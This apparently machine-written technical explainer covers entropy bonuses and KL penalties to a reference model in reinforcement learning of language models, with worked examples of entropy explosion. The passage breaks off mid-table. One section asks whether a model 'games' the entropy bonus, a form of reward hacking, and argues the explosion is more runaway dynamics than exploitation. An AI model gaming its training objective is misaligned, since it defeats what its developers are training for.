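# KL penalties to a reference model as a limit on noise-driven entropy growth in language-model reinforcement learning

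## What are the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the reference model?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already predict text well, to improve its mathematics, programming or handling of instructions. The score is rarely the only term in the objective. Many recipes add an entropy bonus, which keeps the model's outputs varied. Many also subtract a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model, the version from which reinforcement learning started. The penalty is named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who defined the underlying measure.

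A model can increase its entropy bonus by spreading probability over meaningless tokens, but the KL penalty discourages this. How well the penalty works depends on exactly how both terms are defined.

### The language model as a policy

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. Repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the text produces a response. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, so a language model is a policy. The situation $s$ is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats language models this way. The probability of a whole response is the product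 of its next-token probabilities, so fixing the prompt and sampling from there defines a policy, written $\pi$. The paper's model, GPT-2, chose among 50,257 tokens at each position. The examples below use a round vocabulary size of 100,000.

To score the texts, Ziegler and colleagues trained a second model, a reward model, to predict which of several texts a person would prefer. Much recent work replaces the reward model with a program. *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook by Verma (2026), describes the score as coming from a unit test, an exact-match check or a similar computation. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that a verification function takes the reward model's place and the rest of the loop stays the same.

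### From right-or-wrong answers to an update

A policy-gradient method turns scores into changes of the model's parameters $\theta$. For each sampled token it moves the parameters in the direction

$$\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\hat A$, the advantage, measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that situation and a negative one makes it less likely. The "than expected" part matters in practice. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a paper on game-playing and control, explains that subtracting a baseline from the raw return leaves the gradient estimate unbiased and lowers its variance.

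Older methods train a separate network to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. GRPO subtracts this mean from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response receives the result as its advantage. DeepSeekMath used a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version now common for verifiable rewards, in which a response earns 1 if the verifier accepts its answer and 0 otherwise.

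Suppose a prompt gets eight responses and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right response has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.58$. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success pushes harder. Two consequences bear on what follows:

- If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero. On that prompt the reward pushes the model nowhere, and any entropy bonus or KL penalty acts alone.
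- The advantage belongs to the whole response. A stray token in the middle of a correct solution gets the same 1.73 as the decisive step.

GRPO also inherits clipping from PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Clipping uses the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch. Once this ratio has moved past $1\pm\epsilon$ (say, $\epsilon = 0.2$) in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. This removes an incentive but doesn't set a limit, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. Because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ also changes during training, clipping slows the policy down but doesn't keep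 it close to any fixed policy.

### Token entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the next token it is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. A policy that is certain of the next token has entropy zero. For an even choice among $n$ tokens the formula gives $\log n$.

If ten tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 would all continue the sentence sensibly and the policy divides its probability evenly among them, its entropy is $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats. If the policy instead divides its probability evenly over the entire vocabulary, nearly every token it samples is junk, and its entropy is $\log 100{,}000 = 11.51$ nats, which is the maximum and five times the entropy in the ten-token case.

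Training logs usually show token entropy averaged over the positions of sampled responses. This average is far lower than either of these values because most positions in a text leave little to decide. An average of 0.4 nats corresponds to an even choice among about 1.5 tokens. The average differs from the entropy of complete responses, which adds up over positions, and from the entropy of final answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training on random rewards, draws these distinctions and adds that none of the quantities measures whether the likely responses are correct. Entropy is calculated only from probabilities, regardless of what the tokens mean.

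The entropy bonus is this quantity times a coefficient $\alpha$, added to the objective.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually a frozen copy of the policy $\pi$ from before reinforcement learning, most often taken after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. DeepSeekMath also describes an iterative variant that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round. The reference model is different from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is never more than one batch behind $\pi$.

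The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability for a token to the reference model's, taken over tokens drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

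A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see how it behaves. After the words "The sky is", let the reference model give "blue" a probability of 0.600, "grey" 0.399 and the fragment "qx" 0.001. Now let training take 0.1 away from "blue". If the 0.1 goes to "grey", the divergence is

$$0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.499\log\tfrac{0.499}{0.399} + 0 = -0.091 + 0.112 = 0.020 \text{ nats}$$

(after rounding). If it goes to "qx" instead, the divergence is

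$$0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.6} + 0 + 0.101\log\tfrac{0.101}{0.001} = -0.091 + 0.466 = 0.375 \text{ nats}.$$

Both moves shift the same amount of probability, but the move to the junk token adds about eighteen times as much to the KL penalty. Nearly all of that comes from the logarithm of 101, the factor by which the policy has raised the probability of a token that is very unlikely under the reference model.

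The order of the two arguments matters. Lambert and most writers on language models use "reverse KL" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's own tokens. Swapping the two models gives the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is only 0.105 nats for the "qx" case. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, however, calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ "forward". Here "KL penalty" means the reverse KL times a coefficient $\beta$, subtracted from the objective, unless the text says otherwise.

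### One objective, two targets

With both terms in place, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response sampled from $\pi$, $r$ the reward, and the last two averages run over the positions $s$ in the sampled responses. Many published recipes are special cases. DeepSeekMath's objective has no entropy bonus ($\alpha = 0$) and sets $\beta = 0.04$, and game-playing systems typically have the bonus and no reference model.

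Values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable across papers. Ziegler and colleagues penalized the divergence of the entire response, which is a sum over tokens, while GRPO averages over tokens. In two of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at 6 or 10 nats for a 24-token continuation, which is 0.25 or 0.42 nats per token.

The bonus and the penalty look like different kinds of thing, one a measure of spread and the other a measure of distance. But the bonus is a distance too. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the probability $1/V$. Then

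$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a) + \log V = \log V - H(\pi).$$

Since $\log V$ is a constant, adding $\alpha H(\pi)$ has the same effect on training as subtracting $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|u)$. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) use this in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* to treat the entropy bonus as a special case of the KL penalty, in which the reference policy is uniform. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) repeat the point in *Will it Blend?* and add that a reference policy can also encode prior knowledge, which the uniform distribution does not.

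So the objective contains two KL penalties with two different targets. One pulls the policy toward giving all tokens equal probability. The other pulls it toward the language that the model produced before reinforcement learning began. The three-token example shows them disagreeing:

| Next-token distribution (blue, grey, qx) | Entropy | KL to uniform | KL to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model: 0.600, 0.399, 0.001 | 0.680 | 0.419 | 0 |
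| 0.1 moved to "grey": 0.500, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.700 | 0.398 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 moved to "qx": 0.500, 0.399, 0.101 | 0.945 | 0.154 | 0.375 |

The move to "qx" gives a much larger entropy bonus than the other move, but also a much larger KL penalty. With a real vocabulary, the uniform distribution that the bonus favors is very far away. A policy that chooses evenly among ten sensible tokens is still $11.51 - 2.30 = 9.21$ nats short of uniform. Where the policy settles between the uniform distribution and the reference model depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the reward.

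### Where the two terms came from

The entropy bonus comes from control and game-playing. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits it to Ronald Williams and Jing Peng in 1991 and reports that it helped agents on tasks such as Atari games by discouraging "premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". An agent that finds a mediocre strategy early may otherwise stop trying anything else. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues later listed the bonus as an optional part of the PPO objective, and it reached language models through PPO. Taricco's review, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traces the idea further back, to maximum-entropy inference and to certain solvable problems in control theory.

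The KL penalty also has roots in control theory, but it entered the field through sequence models. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) took a sequence model trained on data, treated it as a prior policy, and trained a new policy to maximise a reward while staying close to that prior. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to large pretrained language models and human preferences. They used the penalty to keep the policy within the range of texts where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, they relied on it for coherent, on-topic prose, since the labellers judged only style. They also wrote that it "plays the role of an entropy bonus", a reason that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) repeats.

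This last one sounds odd for a term whose job here is to limit entropy. Splitting the logarithm shows how both can be true:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big].$$

The KL penalty includes an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$. Unlike a plain entropy bonus, it also has a term that penalizes each sampled token more heavily the less likely that token is under the reference model. This term is 0.9 nats for a token with a reference probability of 0.4 and 6.9 nats for one with a probability of 0.001. The KL penalty therefore encourages variety among tokens that are plausible under the reference model and discourages it elsewhere.

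### Two opposite failures

The first failure is entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes nearly deterministic and stops exploring. Training on reward alone encourages this. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Many responses do tie when rewards are right-or-wrong, but nothing in the reward favours keeping more than one of them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained models to write database queries, reports that token entropy in a run without a KL penalty fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, after which accuracy levelled off. A small KL penalty early in training slowed the fall, as one would expect, since the penalty includes an entropy bonus.

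The opposite failure is degenerate entropy inflation, in which entropy grows because probability shifts to meaningless tokens, while the number of different sensible answers stays the same or shrinks. Papers often call the sudden form an entropy explosion. Taricco lists collapse and "unhelpful randomness" as the main risks for language models trained on verifiable rewards, and Verma devotes a chapter to the "entropy-explosion trap", directly after the one on collapse.

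With the same entropy bonus coefficient, entropy can rise or fall depending on the training data. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning models, describes training a 3-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus on two datasets. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the dataset contained only mathematics problems, but it rose far too high with the same coefficient when the dataset mixed mathematics and code.

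## Why does an entropy bonus push a language model toward gibberish?

A policy can gain entropy by spreading probability over several sensible continuations or by moving it to junk tokens. Moving the same amount of probability to junk tokens raises entropy more, because at any given position the vocabulary contains far more junk tokens than sensible ones.

### Counting the noise tokens

Take a position where the policy is certain of the next token, so that its entropy is zero, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Moving 1% of the probability to a single alternative gives an entropy of

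$$-0.99\log 0.99 - 0.01\log 0.01 = 0.056 \text{ nats}.$$

Spreading the same 1% evenly over all 99,999 other tokens gives 0.171 nats, three times as much. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability leaves the certain token and $n$ other tokens divide it equally, the entropy is

$$H = -\varepsilon\log\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\log n.$$

The first two terms depend only on how much probability moves, while the last also depends on how many tokens share that probability. In the example, the last term accounts for 0.115 of the 0.171 nats.

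The number of sensible tokens is also limited. Once a policy divides its probability evenly among ten sensible tokens, it can raise its entropy only by giving probability to other tokens. Spreading 1% evenly over the other 99,990 tokens in the vocabulary adds 0.148 nats.

The entropy bonus does little harm in the games and control problems where it was first used. With four possible moves, taking 1% of the probability from a move that was certain and spreading it over the other three adds 0.067 nats of entropy, barely more than giving it all to one of them, and a random move is still legal. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with simulated robots, whose actions consist of three to six numbers and whose episodes last up to about a thousand steps. A language model chooses among a hundred thousand tokens or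 more, several thousand times in a row.

### How the gradient reaches the junk

A large possible gain doesn't mean that training will find it. Gradient ascent follows the local slope, so the slope is what counts. A language model computes a number $z_a$, called a logit, for every token and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_a = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Differentiating the entropy with respect to one logit gives

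$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi_a(\log \pi_a + H).$$

This is the one-step, zero-reward case of a gradient that Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives for whole responses.

The bonus raises a token's logit if the token's probability is below $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy at that position, and lowers it if the probability is above. At an entropy of 0.4 nats, this threshold is 0.67, so at most one token can be above it. The bonus raises the logit of every token below it, including both a good second choice and a stray fragment of Cyrillic.

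The size of the push is roughly proportional to the token's probability. In the example with 1% spread over 99,999 tokens, each junk logit gets a push of only 0.0000016, but together the pushes add up to 0.159. A single alternative holding the same 1% would get 0.045. The sum matters because a network computes all its logits from the same internal state. A parameter change that brings the logits closer together, or that only lowers the leading one, raises the probability of all the junk tokens at once.

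The combined push depends strongly on how much probability the junk already has. For one leading token and 99,999 junk tokens that share the rest evenly, the formula gives:

| Probability on junk | Token entropy (nats) | Combined push on junk logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| 0.1 | 1.476 | 1.234 |
| 0.5 | 6.450 | 2.878 |
| 0.9 | 10.687 | 0.838 |

The push grows more than a thousandfold between the first row and the fourth, then weakens, reaching zero when the distribution is uniform. At most positions, the distribution of a freshly pretrained model is near the top of the table, where the bonus has very little effect. If something moves the distribution down a row or two, the push becomes much stronger.

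### One odd token disturbs the next

When a stray fragment appears in the middle of a derivation, the text no longer resembles the language model's training data, and the model's distribution over the next token tends to be flatter. Jiang and colleagues suggest a chain reaction in which "uncertainty begets uncertainty" as a possible explanation for their before-and-after comparison of entropy along whole responses, but they don't isolate the effect of one odd token on the next.

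Long responses make such an event very likely. If junk has only 0.1% of the probability at each position, a response of 3,072 tokens (the limit in their experiments) contains three junk tokens on average and has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Positions after a junk token have flatter distributions, where the bonus pushes harder, as the table shows.

Whether the bonus also directly rewards a token for causing confusion later depends on the implementation. Shen's exact gradient of the summed entropy credits each token with the entropy of everything that follows it, so a token that leads to confusion becomes more likely. The loss in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* by He, Liu and colleagues (2025) contains no such credit. It takes the entropy at each position of responses already sampled and treats the preceding text as fixed, so the cascade is a side effect.

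### Shen's bound on the cost

Shen also puts a theoretical limit on how much reward an entropy bonus can cost. Let $T$ be the maximum response length, $V$ the vocabulary size, $N$ the number of optimal responses to the prompt, and $g$ the size of the gradient that remains when training stops. For a softmax policy,

$$\text{reward lost} \;\le\; \frac{g^2}{2\alpha C} + \alpha\,(T\log V - \log N),$$

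where $C$ depends on the policy. (Shen writes the second term as $\lambda H\log(|\mathcal{A}|/|\mathcal{A}^*_H|^{1/H})$, with $H$ for the response length and $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the vocabulary size.)

The bonus makes the first term proportional to $g^2$ instead of $g$, which is an improvement when $g$ is small. The second term is the drawback of the bonus. A policy that chooses uniformly at every position has an entropy of $T\log V$ over the whole response, while a policy that produces only optimal responses has an entropy of at most $\log N$. Multiplying the difference by $\alpha$ converts this loss of entropy into units of reward.

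The bound is useless for predicting the outcome of an actual run. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $T = 3{,}072$ and $V = 100{,}000$, the second term can reach 35, although a policy that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can't lose more than 1. The first term is no tighter, since $C$ contains the square of the smallest token probability. The bound does show, however, that the loss in reward grows in proportion to the length of the response and with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and shrinks when more responses count as optimal.

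To check the dependence on $N$, Shen ran a synthetic single-step test with 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 actions were optimal and earned a reward of 1, another 500 earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. Each batch had 64 samples. Shen chose the bonus coefficients by grid search (0.0005 in most cases) and averaged the results over 20 runs. The entropy bonus improved results when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or 1 were.

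This fits the bound, but it tests something narrower than the slide into gibberish. Shen drew the starting logits from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for the optimal actions and 500 others, and 0 for the rest. That puts the starting entropy at about 11.0 nats out of a possible 11.5. The policy starts nearly uniform and has to learn to concentrate its probability, whereas a language model starts with most of its probability on a few tokens. The test also has only one step, so it can't show any effect of length.

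### What happened in training runs

Jiang and colleagues examined what a model writes after its entropy explodes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, an upper clipping bound of 0.28, and no KL penalty. At each step, they sampled 8 responses to each of 128 prompts and updated the policy 16 times on that batch. Entropy exploded at step 40, after about 640 updates.

They then gave the original and the exploded model the same competition problem. In the original model, a small group of meaningful tokens held nearly all the probability for the first token of the response. In the exploded model, the distribution over the vocabulary was almost uniform, and many of the top-ranked tokens were meaningless. Its responses were mostly meaningless strings, with high entropy at almost every position, whereas the original model had high entropy at only a few.

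When the same recipe used a coefficient of 0.001, a fifth of the value that destroyed the model, entropy didn't explode, but the bonus had little effect. Entropy fell early in training, much as it did without a bonus, and average accuracy over five benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% without the bonus.

He et al. found a gap of the same size at lower values. They started from an intermediate checkpoint of one of their own 7-billion-parameter models, trained without a KL penalty, and compared five entropy-bonus coefficients. With 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, which happened sooner with larger coefficients. With 0.0001, entropy fell steadily toward zero. If a safe and useful value exists for that setup, it lies between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

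In an early experiment in the same report, by contrast, a coefficient of 0.005 held off entropy collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test accuracy. He and colleagues later concluded that the effect depends heavily on both the coefficient and the training data. Their good evidence for the role of the data comes from two runs that used a coefficient of 0.001 and differed only in their sets of mathematics problems. Entropy declined steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

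*Magistral* describes the same pattern between mathematics alone and mathematics mixed with code, whereas He and colleagues used only mathematics. A plausible reason is that training on rewards lowers entropy by itself, at a rate that depends on the problems. The reward term quickly concentrates the policy when many prompts have a likely response that is also correct. When few do, entropy falls more slowly, so the same bonus has less of a decrease to counteract.

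Verma similarly argues that a constant bonus opposes a pressure that changes during training, so a coefficient that balances the two at one point will be too weak or too strong at another. Verma's example is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching for documents. Without a bonus, its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. Two later versions with a bonus either collapsed again or degenerated into noise, depending on the coefficient. The chapter on these versions doesn't give the coefficients, so they illustrate the pattern but don't help locate the threshold.

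The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on how difficult the problems are. In *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on easy school problems and on hard competition problems. Moderate bonuses raised accuracy on the hard set and lowered it on the easy one. With a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy fell suddenly and response length rose sharply on both.

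Entropy can become unstable without the model producing gibberish. Shen trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a constant entropy-bonus coefficient of 0.002. Its entropy was stable at first, then began to swing widely after about 175 to 200 steps, around when its test score stopped rising. The best checkpoint still beat training without a bonus on four of six benchmarks. In another of Shen's runs, with a modified bonus, entropy rose sharply and the responses filled with repeated reasoning, but accuracy held up. An entropy curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these runs from those in which Jiang and colleagues found meaningless strings.

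Leaving unlikely tokens out of the bonus doesn't guarantee stability. Jiang and colleagues' method counts only the most likely tokens at the most uncertain positions and keeps the resulting entropy near its starting value. When they removed the second part, entropy rose far too high even with a coefficient of 0.0001. The set of most likely tokens comes from the current policy, so it grows as the policy flattens.

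### Does the model "game" the bonus?

Verma writes that a model with too large a coefficient "games the entropy bonus", suggesting that it can increase the objective by becoming more uncertain. Simple arithmetic can test this claim. The estimates below combine the published settings with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and don't come from any of these papers.

Suppose the bonus is $\alpha$ times the average entropy per token. It can't exceed $\alpha\log V$, which is 0.058 for $\alpha = 0.005$, while a correct answer earns 1. Giving up all correct answers for uniform noise would then improve the objective only on prompts where the policy succeeds less than about 6% of the time. The model that Jiang and colleagues trained already averaged 21% on their benchmarks before reinforcement learning. By this count, the entropy explosion left the model with a lower value of its own objective than it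 had at the start, so it does not look like an exploit of that objective. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, however, the coefficient is 0.1, so the largest possible bonus is 1.15 and noise could score higher than a correct answer.

If the bonus uses summed entropy, as in Shen's theory, it scales with response length. A response of 3,072 uniformly random tokens then earns a bonus of $0.005 \times 3{,}072 \times 11.5 = 177$, which easily outweighs the task reward.

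A recipe can have this second exchange rate even if its formula contains an average. The formula used by He and colleagues sums the reward and entropy terms over all the tokens in a batch and divides the total by the number of tokens. Each token carries the full advantage of its response, so the gradient of the expected reward is also a sum over tokens, and the division shrinks it by the same factor as the entropy. Only the ratio of the two affects where the policy goes. For responses of similar length, that ratio is one unit of reward to $\alpha$ times the summed entropy. In the formulas of Jiang and colleagues, the division applies only to the bonus, so the estimate of 0.06 holds for their run if the code follows the formulas.

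The table shows both counts. It uses the maximum response length (3,072 tokens for Jiang and colleagues, 16,000 for He and colleagues) because a nearly uniform policy almost never picks the token that ends a response.

| Run and coefficient | Largest bonus, averaged | Largest bonus, summed | Entropy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 0.001 | 0.012 | 35 | fell early |
| Jiang and colleagues, 0.005 | 0.058 | 177 | exploded |
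| He and colleagues, 0.0001 | 0.001 | 18 | fell toward zero |
| He and colleagues, 0.0005 | 0.006 | 92 | rose sharply |
| He and colleagues, 0.01 | 0.115 | 1,842 | rose sharply, soonest |

Noise would increase the total objective in every row if the bonus is summed, including the two rows where entropy fell. With an averaged bonus, it would do so only on prompts that the policy almost always fails. So whether noise would yield a higher objective doesn't determine whether entropy grows. No fixed summed bonus marks the threshold either, though the rows might suggest one somewhere between 35 and 92, because He and colleagues saw opposite trends on two datasets.

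The entropy explosion looks more like runaway training dynamics than a strategy. Gradient ascent takes small steps along an estimated slope, without comparing the current policy to the uniform one. The reward term in that estimate depends on sampled tokens, so if a particular junk token doesn't appear in a batch, no failed response counts against it directly. The entropy bonus still covers the entire vocabulary at every position in every update. He and colleagues suspect that this is why entropy remained unstable in some of their runs even when they adjusted the coefficient automatically.

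Clipping adds to the imbalance. He and colleagues clip the reward term of their loss but not the entropy term. Over several updates on one batch, more and more tokens reach the clipping bound and stop contributing to the reward gradient, while the entropy bonus continues to act. The instability they reported occurred with four updates per batch, and they found entropy acceptably stable with one or two. Jiang and colleagues used sixteen updates per batch.

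Wrong responses can then lead to more wrong responses, because the bonus is the only source of gradient on any prompt whose responses are all wrong. With eight responses per prompt, this happens 17% of the time when each response has a 20% chance of being right, and 66% of the time when the chance is 5%. As noise makes more groups fail, less reward gradient remains to counteract it. He and colleagues discard groups in which every advantage is zero, because such groups raise the relative weight of the entropy term. *Magistral*'s recipe discards them too. Entropy still grew out of control in both projects, so losing the reward signal can speed up an entropy explosion but isn't necessary for one.

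## How far does the penalty limit entropy, and which noise gets through?

Jiang et al. and He et al. both saw entropy explode in runs with an entropy bonus and no KL penalty. When every token gets the same reward, the bonus alone pushes the policy toward uniform noise. Adding the penalty pushes it instead toward the reference model sampled at a higher temperature, and the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ determines how much higher. The penalty works well against noise that is very unlikely under the reference model, but some noise is more likely under that model.

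### The best policy under both terms

The KL penalty is an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$ plus a charge for tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, a split that *2D-DPO* (2024), a paper on training from human preferences, also writes out token by token. Adding the separate entropy bonus gives, for one position,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big] + (\alpha+\beta)\,H(\pi),$$

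where $r(a)$ is the reward that the policy can expect after choosing token $a$. Only the $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ term holds noise back.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)}{\alpha+\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking the logarithm of this definition and substituting it into the objective gives

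$$J(\pi) = (\alpha+\beta)\big[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. When $\alpha = 0$, $\pi^*$ becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian update of the reference model. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, derive the same special case with Lagrange multipliers and point out that this optimum follows from the objective regardless of the training algorithm.

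*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result's exponential form to control theory in the 2000s and to Ziebart's work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in 2010, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Papers that include both coefficients use conflicting notation. The $\alpha$ in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is $\alpha+\beta$ in the notation used here, and the $\alpha$ in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) is $1+\alpha/\beta$. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), $\alpha$ is the exponent on the reference model, and in *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021), a paper on general reinforcement learning, it is 1 minus that exponent.

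Call the exponent $\gamma = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If all tokens have the same expected reward, the reward factor cancels and the optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\gamma$, rescaled. Sampling at temperature $T$ means raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, so the optimum is the reference model sampled at temperature

$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma} = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Doubling both coefficients leaves this temperature unchanged but reduces the reward's influence. When $\beta = 0$, the exponent is zero, so the reference model drops out and the optimum is uniform over the vocabulary. When $\alpha = 0$, the temperature is 1. The penalty can then bring the policy back to the reference model's level of noise, but only the reward can reduce the noise further.

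### How much noise is left

Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. At some position, let ten sensible tokens share 99% of the reference probability evenly, so that each has 0.099. The other 99,990 tokens share the remaining 1%, about $10^{-7}$ each. For $\alpha = \beta/9$ the exponent is 0.9. The sensible tokens then have a combined weight of $10 \times 0.099^{0.9} = 1.248$ and the noise tokens $99{,}990 \times (10^{-7})^{0.9} = 0.050$, which makes the noise share $0.050/1.298$, or 3.9%. The same calculation for other ratios gives:

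| Entropy coefficient | Temperature | Noise share at the optimum | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 1 | 1.0% | 2.45 |
| $\alpha = \beta/9$ | 1.11 | 3.9% | 2.82 |
| $\alpha = \beta/4$ | 1.25 | 13.8% | 3.97 |
| $\alpha = \beta/2$ | 1.5 | 50.2% | 7.62 |
| $\alpha = \beta$ | 2 | 91.0% | 10.98 |
| $\beta = 0$, any $\alpha > 0$ | infinite | 99.99% | 11.51 |

The penalty sets a limit in every row except the last, but the limit is useful only when $\alpha$ is well below $\beta$, and it weakens quickly as $\alpha$ rises. Doubling the bonus from $\beta/4$ to $\beta/2$ raises the policy's share of noise tokens from one in seven to one in two.

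A formula shows where the steep part lies. If $k$ sensible tokens share a reference probability of $1-\varepsilon$ evenly and $n$ noise tokens share $\varepsilon$, then the noise share $p$ at the optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (1-\gamma)\log\frac{n}{k} + \gamma\log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The left side is the log odds of noise. The right side is a weighted average of the log odds under a uniform distribution, which depend only on counting tokens, and the log odds under the reference model. Noise reaches one half when

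$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} = \frac{\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)}{\log(n/k)}.$$

In the example this ratio is 0.50. If the reference model gives noise only 0.01% instead of 1%, the ratio is 1.0, and for one in a million it is 1.5. A cleaner reference model therefore allows a larger bonus, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its noise. The example also assumes that the noise tokens share their probability evenly, which is the worst case for a given total. Real models spread it unevenly, which makes the sum smaller when each token's probability is raised to a power below 1.

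Even small noise shares add up over a whole response. With 0.01% noise in the reference model, a 3,072-token response has a 26% chance of containing at least one noise token. At $\alpha = \beta/9$, the noise share rises to 0.063% and the chance to 86%.

### Why the penalty can stop a runaway

The optimum describes where training should end up, but the entropy explosions looked more like runaway dynamics than like a search for the best policy. The penalty also changes those dynamics. Take again one leading token and 99,999 junk tokens that share the remaining probability $p$ evenly, and let the reference model give the junk a total of 0.0001. Differentiating both terms shows how hard each pushes on the junk logits, in opposite directions:

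| Probability on junk | Upward push from the bonus | Downward push from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.159 $\alpha$ | 0.046 $\beta$ |
| 0.1 | 1.234 $\alpha$ | 0.631 $\beta$ |
| 0.5 | 2.878 $\alpha$ | 2.303 $\beta$ |
| 0.9 | 0.838 $\alpha$ | 1.027 $\beta$ |
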